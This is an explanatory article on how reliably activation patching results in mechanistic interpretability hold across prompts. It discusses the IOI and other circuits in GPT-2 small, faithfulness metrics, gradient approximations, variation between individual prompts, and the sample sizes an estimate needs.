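# How reliably activation patching results hold across prompts

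## What does an activation patching result claim, and about which prompts?

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt, saves some of the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and inserts them into a run on a second prompt. If the output changes, the part that computed those numbers matters to the behaviour, at least on that pair of prompts. Researchers also call this causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis. The method is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by their internal parts.

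Few published results concern a single pair of prompts. Researchers typically average over hundreds of pairs, which a short program generates by filling in the blanks in a few sentence templates. They then draw a conclusion about the model, such as that certain components pick out the indirect object of a sentence. The conclusion usually extends beyond the prompts tested, and how far the evidence supports it depends on which prompts were included in the average.

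### The parts that researchers patch

The models studied here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the last word of a sentence can bring in a name from the beginning. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks transform the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model used in much of this work, has 12 layers, each with one MLP block and 12 heads, for a total of 144 heads.

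These components all add to one shared stream, so each receives the summed output of everything before it. Researchers can draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small. A patch can replace the whole residual stream at one position, the output of one head or neuron, or only the signal along one edge.

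### One experiment on one pair of prompts

The most studied example is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with the name of its indirect object. In Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt differs only in replacing the second "John" with "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". The score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

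*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt while the researcher saves the output of every head. The logit difference is 3.2, in favour of "Mary".
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is −2.8, in favour of "John".
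3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one head with its saved value from the clean run. The logit difference is now −1.3.

The patch has moved the score by 1.5 logits. To make effects comparable, Zhang and Nanda divide by the whole distance between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{-1.3 - (-2.8)}{3.2 - (-2.8)} = 0.25$$

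A recovery of 0 means the patch restored none of the clean behaviour, and 1 means it restored all of it. Patching this head restored a quarter of the clean behaviour.

That quarter concerns only the difference between the two prompts. Both sentences have the same grammar and need a name next, so the experiment cannot detect the parts of the model that predict a name rather than some other kind of word. The prompts also differ both in which name is the answer and in where that name appears in the opening clause, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A single pair is also noisy. Nanda points out that "John" is a more common token than "Mary", and that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small favours it by about 1 logit, a third of the total logit difference of 3. The bias cancels if the experiment is also run with the prompts swapped.

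Even on the same prompts, a component can appear important when patched in one direction and unimportant when patched in the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes denoising from noising. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Suppose a later component works only when it receives signals from both A and B. Restoring A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either signal is enough, restoring A restores the behaviour, and corrupting A doesn't break it because B still provides a signal.

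### From one pair to an average, and from averages to a circuit

Suppose the same head shows recoveries of 0.25, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.00 (again invented) on four pairs with different names and places. The mean, 0.20, fills one cell in a heatmap with layers down the side and heads along the top, and the researcher repeats the procedure for the other 143 heads. Four recoveries of 0.20 would have produced the same cell, so the heatmap doesn't show whether recovery varies between prompts. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 IOI prompts in this way, and counted a head as detected when its effect was two standard deviations from the mean effect.

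Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the quantity behind each cell in a form that makes the role of the prompts explicit. Let $Y(x, m)$ be the score when the model processes prompt $x$ while the researcher holds component $e$ at the value $m$, and let $M_e(x)$ be the value that the component takes naturally on $x$. The effect for one pair is then

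$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x)),$$

the patched run minus the clean run. This is the noising direction, so a component that helps the behaviour gets a negative $S$. The target is the mean over all the pairs that the claim is meant to cover:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}})\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the mean over pairs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, which consists of the prompt population and the rule that pairs each prompt with a corrupted one. Researchers can't run the model on all of $\mathcal{D}$, so they estimate $\mu_e$ by averaging the effects over a finite sample of pairs.

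The quantity $\mu_e$ is undefined until $\mathcal{D}$ is specified. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that every interpretability study should name its estimand, the exact quantity it aims to measure, separately from the procedure that estimates it. By their account, a patching experiment supports a claim about how an edit changes a chosen score over a set of prompts, but does not establish that the component is *the* mechanism or that the effect will appear on new kinds of input. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise say that patching supports no claim about the model's behaviour outside the prompt distribution used.

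To get from averages to a circuit, the researcher ranks components or edges by the size of their average effect, ignoring the sign to keep those that work against the behaviour, and retains the ones above a threshold or the top $n$. Hanna and colleagues use a greedy search instead of a cut-off, then delete any node that has lost all its inputs or all its outputs. They aim for circuits of 1–2% of the edges, or roughly 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small. Selection either keeps or drops each edge, so it can keep one and drop another with nearly the same average effect.

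### The original IOI circuit and its templates

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) made IOI a standard case. The study traced the task in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads in seven classes. In outline, duplicate-token heads detect that one name has occurred twice, S-inhibition heads steer attention away from that name, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers found these heads using path patching, a variant that lets a patch act only along chosen routes, and averaged over more than 200 prompt pairs.

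Their prompts came from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". Each template has two versions, one for each order of the names in the opening clause. The program drew names from a list of 100 and places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. The names alone give 9,900 ordered pairs, so the program can generate a very large number of different prompts, but they all use one of 30 template versions. On 100,000 such prompts, the model had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

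Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with an average over sentences from the same template, with three unrelated names in the slots. The circuit's 26 heads kept the logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's, or 87% of its performance. Because the averages came from the same template, the heads outside the circuit still supplied whatever those sentences share, such as their grammar. The 87% therefore measures how well the 26 heads choose between two names when the rest of the sentence is given.

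Researchers call this kind of figure faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues define it as a ratio that works across tasks with different scores:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

In this formula, $b$ is the full model's score on clean prompts, $b'$ is its score on corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the score when the circuit's edges carry clean activations and all others carry corrupted ones. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's score on clean prompts, and 0 means it matches the full model's score on corrupted prompts, though values can fall outside this range. The ratio also depends on $b'$. With hypothetical scores of $b = 3.5$ and $m = 2.8$, faithfulness is 0.80 if the model scores the two names equally on corrupted prompts ($b' = 0$) and 0.90 if the corrupted prompts reverse its preference ($b' = -3.5$).

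More than one circuit can be highly faithful. Wang and colleagues built a smaller version of their circuit without the backup heads, which take over when the main name movers are missing, or the heads that lower the right answer's logit. It was about as faithful as the full circuit. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the gap reached 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original score. So even on its own 30 frames, the circuit left out something the model can use.

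### Gradient approximations: EAP and EAP-IG

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and every pair. Testing all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 500 pairs would take more than 16 million patched runs. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, replaces those runs with calculus: it treats the model as locally linear and estimates every patch at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges, averaged the scores over prompt pairs and kept the top $k$. This is edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ the score is

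$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(s),$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean prompt $s$ and the corrupted prompt, and $L$ is the task score with its sign reversed. In words, EAP multiplies the change in what $u$ sends by the sensitivity of the result to what $v$ receives.

The weakness is that EAP measures this sensitivity at one point only. If the curve happens to be flat there, EAP rates the edge as unimportant even when the full patch would change the output a great deal. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient at $m$ points on a straight line between the two prompts:

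$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the vectors the model takes as input. $m$ is now the number of steps, and five were enough in practice.

Neither EAP nor EAP-IG reproduces exact patching. Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between EAP and exact scores when a small model completed Python docstrings ($R^2 = 0.27$). In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG scores correlate above 0.8 with exact scores, and that EAP scores always correlate less well. Yet on IOI, the circuits from both methods reached a faithfulness of only about 0.6, while exact patching passed 0.8. More recent results clearly favour EAP-IG. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), EAP-IG circuits with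 5% of the edges had a median faithfulness of 0.90 on the kind of prompts used to find them. Of 59 comparable EAP values, 17 fell below 0.3, including four at or below zero. An unstable EAP result may therefore be due as much to the approximation as to the model.

### Three tasks and the prompts behind them

Much of the evidence on reliability comes from IOI and two other tasks. In subject–verb agreement (SVA), the model must continue a sentence with a verb that matches the subject in number. In Greater-Than, it must complete a span of years with an end year later than the start year.

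| Task | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | A third name, or "Mary", replaces the second "John" | Logit of the right name minus logit of the wrong one |
| SVA | "The keys on the cabinet" | "The key on the cabinet" | Probability (or logit) of agreeing verbs minus that of the others |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | "1701" replaces "1741" | Probability of end years above 41 minus probability of the rest |

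Greater-Than has the narrowest range of prompts of the three. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) filled one template with 120 nouns and 768 start years, which gives about 92,000 sentences. They averaged their heatmaps over 490 of these, five for each two-digit start year. The circuit they found kept roughly 89% of the model's score.

SVA has no such fixed definition. The 2024 study by Hanna and colleagues sampled 2,000 sentences of varied structure from the data in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021), whereas Méloux and colleagues adapted a different generator and varied only singular and plural nouns. Two "SVA circuits" may therefore describe different populations of prompts. The choice of words can also affect the behaviour itself. In one construction that Newman and colleagues tested, GPT-2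 XL preferred the right verb form in 89% of cases with the few verbs used in earlier templates, but in 65% with more than a thousand verbs.

Every result also depends on the chosen corruption and score. Zhang and Nanda found that adding random noise to the second subject identified different heads in GPT-2 small than swapping it for the other name did, whichever score they used. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), twelve circuits that all scored 0.91 or higher under patching scored from 0.24 to 1.00 when zeros replaced everything outside them.

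### Four claims of growing reach

"These heads perform indirect object identification in GPT-2 small" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

On the narrowest reading, the result applies only to new prompts from the same 30 templates, with different names and places. The population is still $\mathcal{D}$, and the tested prompts are a random sample from it, so the estimate differs from $\mu_e$ only by sampling error, which shrinks with more prompts.

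More prompts with the same wording will not help with a claim about other wordings of the task, because those belong to a different population with its own $\mu_e$. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that different IOI templates yield systematically different circuits. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, count such dependence on prompt design as a basic weakness of methods that need pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. Rewording can also change the behaviour that the circuit is supposed to explain. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeats the other name, as in "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day," the full model's logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that never arises in the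 original templates and that the published account of the circuit does not cover.

Activation patching is also harder to apply to natural text, because a sentence from a news story has no ready-made corrupted version and often no single right answer to score. Researchers therefore tend to rely on other evidence. For instance, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on random tokens and found that two heads from their circuit attended to the preceding token more strongly than any other heads in the model. This supports their description of what the two heads do in general, but it doesn't show how much the heads contribute when a sentence about Mary and John comes from a novel rather than a template.

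A claim about another version of the model involves a different component $e$ as well as different prompts. A later training checkpoint or a fine-tuned copy keeps the numbering of the heads, so head 9 in layer 9 has an obvious counterpart. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so that counterpart is lost in a model trained from a different random seed. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers must state a criterion for "the same circuit" before they can test for it. Components in two models may match in function, position, when they appear during training, connections to other components, or region of weight space, and a match on one of these does not guarantee a match on the rest. Wang and colleagues encountered this problem in a first look at GPT-2 medium. A few heads had most of the direct influence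 on the output, as in the small model, but not all of them attended to the two names.

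## What does an averaged heatmap hide about individual prompts?

Suppose a researcher patches four attention heads on ten pairs of prompts and records how many logits each patch adds to the logit difference. All the numbers here are invented.

| Head | Effect on the ten pairs | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 on every pair | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 3.0 on one, 0 on nine | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
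| C | 1.0 on five, −1.0 on five | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| D | 1.2 on five, −0.6 on five | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

In a heatmap of averages, heads A, B and D have the same colour, and C appears to do nothing. Only A fits the usual reading, that the head contributes to the task. B matters on only one pair, perhaps because of an unusual name. C strongly favours the right answer on half the pairs and disfavours it equally strongly on the other half, as it would if it favoured whichever name comes first. D shows a similar pattern, plus a small steady contribution.

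Ranking heads by the size of their average effect, the usual way to build a circuit, keeps B and drops C. Averaging the absolute effects instead would put C first at 1.0 and D second at 0.9, but A and B would still tie at 0.3.

Error bars distinguish A from B but not B from D, because B and D have the same mean and standard deviation. The median distinguishes B from D but not D from A. A plot with one dot per prompt shows all four patterns. So does a grid with a row for each prompt and a column for each head, and sorting the rows by template or name order also shows which prompts produce each pattern. With 144 heads and 500 prompts, the grid has 72,000 cells, which still fits on a page. There are far more edges than heads, so for edges it is more practical to start with a scatter plot of mean against standard deviation, then make dot plots for the edges that end up in the circuit.

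### How much exact effects vary

Méloux and colleagues made this kind of scatter plot for GPT-2 small. They patched every edge exactly, one prompt pair at a time, on IOI and Greater-Than, and divided the standard deviation of each edge's effects by the absolute value of their mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation (CV), is 0 for head A and 3 for heads B and D. For the GPT-2 small edges, it was often close to 0.5.

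If the effects followed a bell curve, a CV of 0.5 would put about two-thirds of prompts between 0.5 and 1.5 times the average effect, and roughly 98% would share the average's sign. Méloux and colleagues conclude that a component's effect is a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property. That seems fair, although a CV of 0.5 is still much closer to head A than to head B. The strength of the effect changes from prompt to prompt, but its direction probably seldom does. The bell curve is an assumption, though, and confirming it would require the individual values.

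EAP, the fast gradient approximation, generally gave scores with a smaller mean and standard deviation than the exact effects, but the mean shrank more, so the CV was higher and often exceeded 1. When it does, on the same bell-curve assumption, at least 16% of prompts would have a score of the opposite sign to the average. Much of that spread comes from the approximation, not the model. A researcher who finds very different EAP scores on different prompts should therefore recompute some of them exactly before drawing conclusions about the mechanism.

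The CV also has a blind spot of its own. It is undefined for head C, whose mean is zero, and it becomes huge for any edge with an average near zero, whether the edge does nothing or has large effects that cancel. And the exact measurements cover one small model and two tasks, because patching every edge on every prompt is so expensive. For larger models, Méloux and colleagues have only approximate scores. (They also trace how this spread changes the selected circuit when the prompts are redrawn, which is a separate matter.)

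### Faithfulness on one prompt at a time

An average can mislead about a whole circuit in the same way. The original IOI circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, but that figure compares the circuit's average with the full model's average. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, computed the percentage separately for each prompt. They replaced the heads outside the circuit with average activations, much as Wang and colleagues had done.

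Scores varied widely across prompts. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was up to 50 percentage points wide, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They also warn that a circuit chosen for its average score may have that average partly because very high and very low scores cancel out. They recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

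The order of averaging and dividing matters a great deal when the scores are this uneven. Take three invented prompts:

| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 88% |
| Prompt 2 | 3.00 | 2.60 | 87% |
| Prompt 3 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 5,000% |

Dividing the circuit's total by the model's total gives 94%, while averaging the three ratios gives about 1,725%. On the real data, Miller and colleagues also found that averaging the per-prompt percentages gave substantially higher figures than dividing the averages.

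Some of the variation comes from name order. Faithfulness was systematically higher when the right answer came second in the opening clause ("When John and Mary went to the store, John…") than when it came first. Averaging over both orders hides this difference.

The score also depends on how the researcher disables the rest of the model. Patching edges instead of whole heads raised it substantially. When the patches also followed the token positions in the circuit's description, the median was well over 100%, even though that version matches the original hypothesis about the circuit most closely. Replacing activations with those from a single corrupted prompt gave a lower score than replacing them with an average, and averaging over more prompts raised the score. So a low score on one prompt may reflect the replacement values as much as the circuit.

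### Can a small denominator explain the extreme scores?

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the variation between prompts is largely benign. They measure unfaithfulness, the distance of the ratio from its ideal value of 1:

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

$Q$ is the change in score between the corrupted and clean prompts. When the full model's score barely changes, $Q_{\text{model}}$ is near zero, and dividing a small gap by it gives a very large $U$.

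An alternative explanation is that a circuit built from averages suits some prompts better than others. Wu and colleagues tested this by finding a separate circuit for each prompt, using their own variant of EAP-IG. Their main example is subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, on prompts of the form "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]", with circuits of about 826 edges. Most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached 20. That prompt's circuit was built from that prompt alone, so a mismatch with other prompts can't be the cause.

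On the same prompt, unfaithfulness also varied erratically with circuit size. It was 0.267 with only 31 edges but around 80 with a larger circuit. Wu and colleagues suggest that a poor circuit can match the full model on one prompt by coincidence. To avoid rewarding such coincidences, they give each circuit the highest unfaithfulness found at its own size or any larger one.

They then compared this worst-case score with the size of the model's behaviour, $Q_{\text{model}}$. Prompts with a small $Q_{\text{model}}$ tended to have the highest unfaithfulness but a smaller absolute gap, $|Q_{\text{circuit}} - Q_{\text{model}}|$. So the circuits with the highest ratios were often quite close to the full model in absolute terms.

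Wu and colleagues attribute this to "selective contribution scaling". When the behaviour is stronger on one prompt than on another, the most important edges contribute much more, while the many minor edges contribute only slightly more. In a simplified example where contributions add up (the numbers are again invented), the edges outside the circuit contribute −0.05 on both a strong and a weak prompt, so the circuit is off by 0.05 each time. On the strong prompt, the circuit's edges contribute 0.50, so the model's total is 0.45 and the ratio is 1.11. On the weak prompt, they contribute 0.06, so the total is 0.01 and the ratio is 6.

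They checked these correlations on every template they used for agreement, IOI and Greater-Than, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, another small language model, and the trends mostly held. They therefore recommend dividing the totals, as Wang and colleagues did, because this gives less weight to prompts on which the model hardly shows the behaviour.

The argument explains scores in the tens of thousands of percent well. It explains Miller and colleagues' interquartile range less well, because that range leaves out the highest- and lowest-scoring quarters of prompts. On IOI, GPT-2 small almost always prefers the right name, and by a large average margin, so denominators near zero should be rare. Wu and colleagues say their account is mainly about extreme cases. Many of their correlations are not statistically significant, which they attribute to templates where nearly every prompt already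 has low unfaithfulness.

The plain gap tends to grow with the strength of the behaviour, so the circuit's largest absolute errors fall on the prompts where the model performs the task most clearly. Division makes those errors look small but doesn't remove them. For Greater-Than, however, the gap first rises with the strength of the behaviour and then falls, and Wu and colleagues removed the prompts in the top 30% of the range before computing the correlation.

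In one of their examples, the difference between two prompts' circuits is hard to call benign. On the prompt "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the right verb form a probability advantage of 0.120, and the prompt's own circuit kept 0.072 of it. When they used the circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and", the advantage became −0.224, a clear preference for the wrong form. The advantage is a difference in probability, so no division is involved. The two circuits had about the same number of edges but a Jaccard index of only 0.13. The example shows that a faithful circuit for one prompt can get another prompt badly wrong, but because the prompts come from different templates, it doesn't show that such reversals happen between prompts with the same wording.

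### How much do the circuits for single prompts share?

Faithfulness compares outputs, so it can't show whether two prompts rely on the same parts of the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared the parts directly by finding a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. The study covered five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters each, on six tasks: IOI, two-digit addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and the easy and challenge halves of a science exam.

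For each prompt, they scored every part of the model with EAP-IG and kept the top 10%. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts (234 to 1,188 per model), and once with individual MLP neurons (about 229,000 to 350,000 per model). They repeated both analyses with relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the same change in activation by a modified gradient.

The shared circuit for a task, $S_P$, consists of the parts that appear in at least a fraction $P$ of the single-prompt circuits. If $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$ and there are $n$ prompts, then

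$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

Reuse is the share of a typical prompt's circuit that belongs to the shared circuit, $S_P$. If a prompt's circuit has 20 parts and 18 of them are in $S_P$, its reuse is 90%. If the circuits were random 10% samples, hardly any part would appear in half of them, so reuse at $P = 50\%$ would be about zero.

Li and Subramani also tested whether a shared circuit is specific to its task. They set the circuit's activations to zero and measured the loss of accuracy on 200 new prompts, then did the same with the shared circuits of the other five tasks. The specificity gap is the loss from removing the task's own circuit minus the average loss from removing another task's circuit. For IOI, a gap of zero means that removing another task's circuit, such as the one for addition, reduces accuracy as much on average as removing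 the IOI circuit does.

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse ($P = 50\%$) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Heads and MLP blocks recur from prompt to prompt but do little to distinguish one task from another, while neurons recur less but distinguish tasks better. Setting activations to their averages instead of zero gave similar results.

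The 88.6% is less reassuring than it looks, partly because the threshold is generous. Mean reuse under EAP-IG was 60.8% when a component had to appear in at least 85% of the circuits, and 38.5% when it had to appear in all of them. The units are also coarse. Gemma 2 2B has eight heads and one MLP block in each of 26 layers, so a circuit with 10% of its 234 components has only 23 members. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. If nearly every prompt's 23 components come from the same 26 MLP blocks, high reuse is almost inevitable and reveals little about how the model solves the task.

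Switching the attribution method changed the circuit more than switching the task did. Under EAP-IG, the head-and-block circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of only 0.23.

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the shared EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, while the other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task. These 17 components look like general-purpose parts that the model needs for almost any task. Components that belonged to one task's circuit but not another's were usually no more task-specific. Addition was the exception, since removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

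High reuse doesn't guarantee that a circuit matters for its task. Li and Subramani compared the damage from removing the shared circuit with that from removing random components of the same number and type. For Boolean logic, the shared circuit recurred reliably, but removing it did little more harm than removing the random components. On most other tasks, the shared circuit was clearly more important.

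Removing the few neurons that recur in at least half of the prompts seriously hurt performance on most tasks, and did more damage than removing the shared heads and blocks. IOI was an exception, with accuracy unchanged. So there is a small common core at the neuron level, but for a typical prompt, about 96% of the important neurons lie outside it. Some of them may resemble head B, with a large effect on a few prompts and little on the rest. An average would either miss these neurons or make them look like weak contributors to every prompt.

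It is unclear how much of this variation comes from the models. EAP-IG and RelP are both approximations, and on a single prompt their errors are not averaged out. Ranking hundreds of thousands of neurons also leaves many near the cut-off, where a small error can change which ones are included. The choice of pairs may add variation too. For addition, Li and Subramani paired each problem with another chosen at random, so a neuron that responds to particular digits could score high with one partner and low with another.

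In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani also tried building circuits from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break activations into more interpretable pieces. These circuits were about as task-specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent between prompts. They suggest that a circuit might be better defined as a fuzzy set that varies with the input.

### Why the same component matters on one prompt and not another

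A component's effect can differ between two prompts even if the component does exactly the same thing on both. Suppose the score equals $m \times b$, where $m$ is the head's output and $b$ is a signal from elsewhere in the model, and the corruption changes $m$ from 1 to 0. Corrupting the head then lowers the score by $b$, which is 3 logits on a prompt where $b = 3$ and zero on a prompt where $b = 0$. If $b$ is 3 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the others, the effects match those of head B. If $b$ is 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, they match those of head C.

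*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure this kind of dependence by comparing noising with denoising. Both change the component between the same two values, but the rest of the model processes the clean prompt in noising and the corrupted prompt in denoising. The interaction term is the noising effect minus the denoising effect, with both signed so that a helpful component's effect is positive. It is zero when the state of the rest of the model doesn't change the component's effect. In the example with $b = 3$, if the corruption also sets $b$ to 0, noising gives 3, denoising gives 0 and the interaction is 3.

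Some interaction is hard to avoid in a transformer, because the residual stream always carries information around the patched component and later layers combine the two. For a smooth score, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is how much the change of prompt alters the component's output, $\delta_B$ is how much it alters everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the later computation, given by the matrix of second derivatives of the score. If the later layers only add the two contributions, the curvature between them is zero and so is the interaction. $\delta_M$, $\delta_B$ and $\bar{H}$ can all differ between prompt pairs.

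Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompts, each paired with a corrupted prompt containing three unrelated names. Head 9 in layer 9, one of the main name movers, had an average denoising effect of 2.575 logits, the largest of any head. Its noising effect was only 0.294 logits, the twelfth largest, because an interaction of −2.281 cancelled most of the denoising effect. A negative interaction means that the head adds less when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt, as would happen if other heads were already supplying the answer.

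The heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern, with denoising effects close to zero and noising effects that were nearly all interaction. This makes sense because a corrupted prompt with three different names has no repetition to detect, and restoring one of these heads leaves the heads it works with corrupted. A researcher who used only denoising would conclude that these heads barely matter, while one who used only noising would badly underrate head 9 in layer 9.

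Groups of heads interact too. Replacing the activations of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact and push towards the wrong name when it is not. For this comparison, Vaidyanathan and colleagues did count individual prompts, and replacing all the heads did less damage than replacing the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The average hides the other 140 pairs, where replacing all the heads did at least as much damage.

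The amount of interaction measured depends largely on the choice of corrupted prompt. When the corrupted IOI prompt only swapped the names, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. For subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in a single word, the correlation was 0.996.

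Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose the interaction term as a warning sign that a conclusion depends on the prompt. A large interaction shows that the component's effect depends on activations elsewhere in the model, which usually differ between prompts, but a small one is weak evidence of stability because the term only compares the two prompts within a pair. In the example above, suppose $b$ is 3 in both the clean and the corrupted version of one pair, and 0 in both versions of another. The interaction is zero for each pair, even though the head's effect differs by 3 between them. This may be what happens in subject–verb agreement, where the interactions are tiny but the circuit for the sentence about senators still reversed the model's preference on the one about teachers.

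Most published interaction terms are also averages over prompts, so they can't show how much of the variation that Méloux and colleagues measured comes from interactions. Measuring that would take one extra patched run for each component and prompt pair, to get the denoising effect as well as the noising effect.

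## How many prompts does a patching estimate need?

A patching average estimates the population mean $\mu_e$ from the pairs that the researcher happened to draw, and another draw would give another average. Suppose the researcher draws $n$ pairs independently, and the component's effects have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across the population. The variances of independent effects add up, so the sum of the effects has a variance of $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the average divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/n$. The square root of this is the standard error (SE), the typical distance between the average and $\mu_e$. As a share of the effect itself, it depends only on the CV and the number of prompts:

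$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \frac{\text{SE}}{|\mu_e|} = \frac{\text{CV}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The CV was often near 0.5 for the exact edge effects that Méloux and colleagues measured, and often above 1 for the EAP scores. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean at a CV of 0.5 and 10% at a CV of 1. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is about 10% of the mean in the first case and 20% in the second.

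| CV | Relative error with 100 prompts | Prompts for a 95% interval of ±10% | Prompts for ±5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 97 | 385 |
| 1 | 10% | 385 | 1,537 |
| 3 | 30% | 3,458 | 13,830 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same standard error for benchmark scores, treating the questions as a sample from a larger, unseen set. Benchmark scores also vary between runs because the model picks its words at random, whereas a patching effect is computed directly from the logits and is the same every time. Reducing the error in a patching estimate therefore requires new pairs rather than repeated runs of the same pair.

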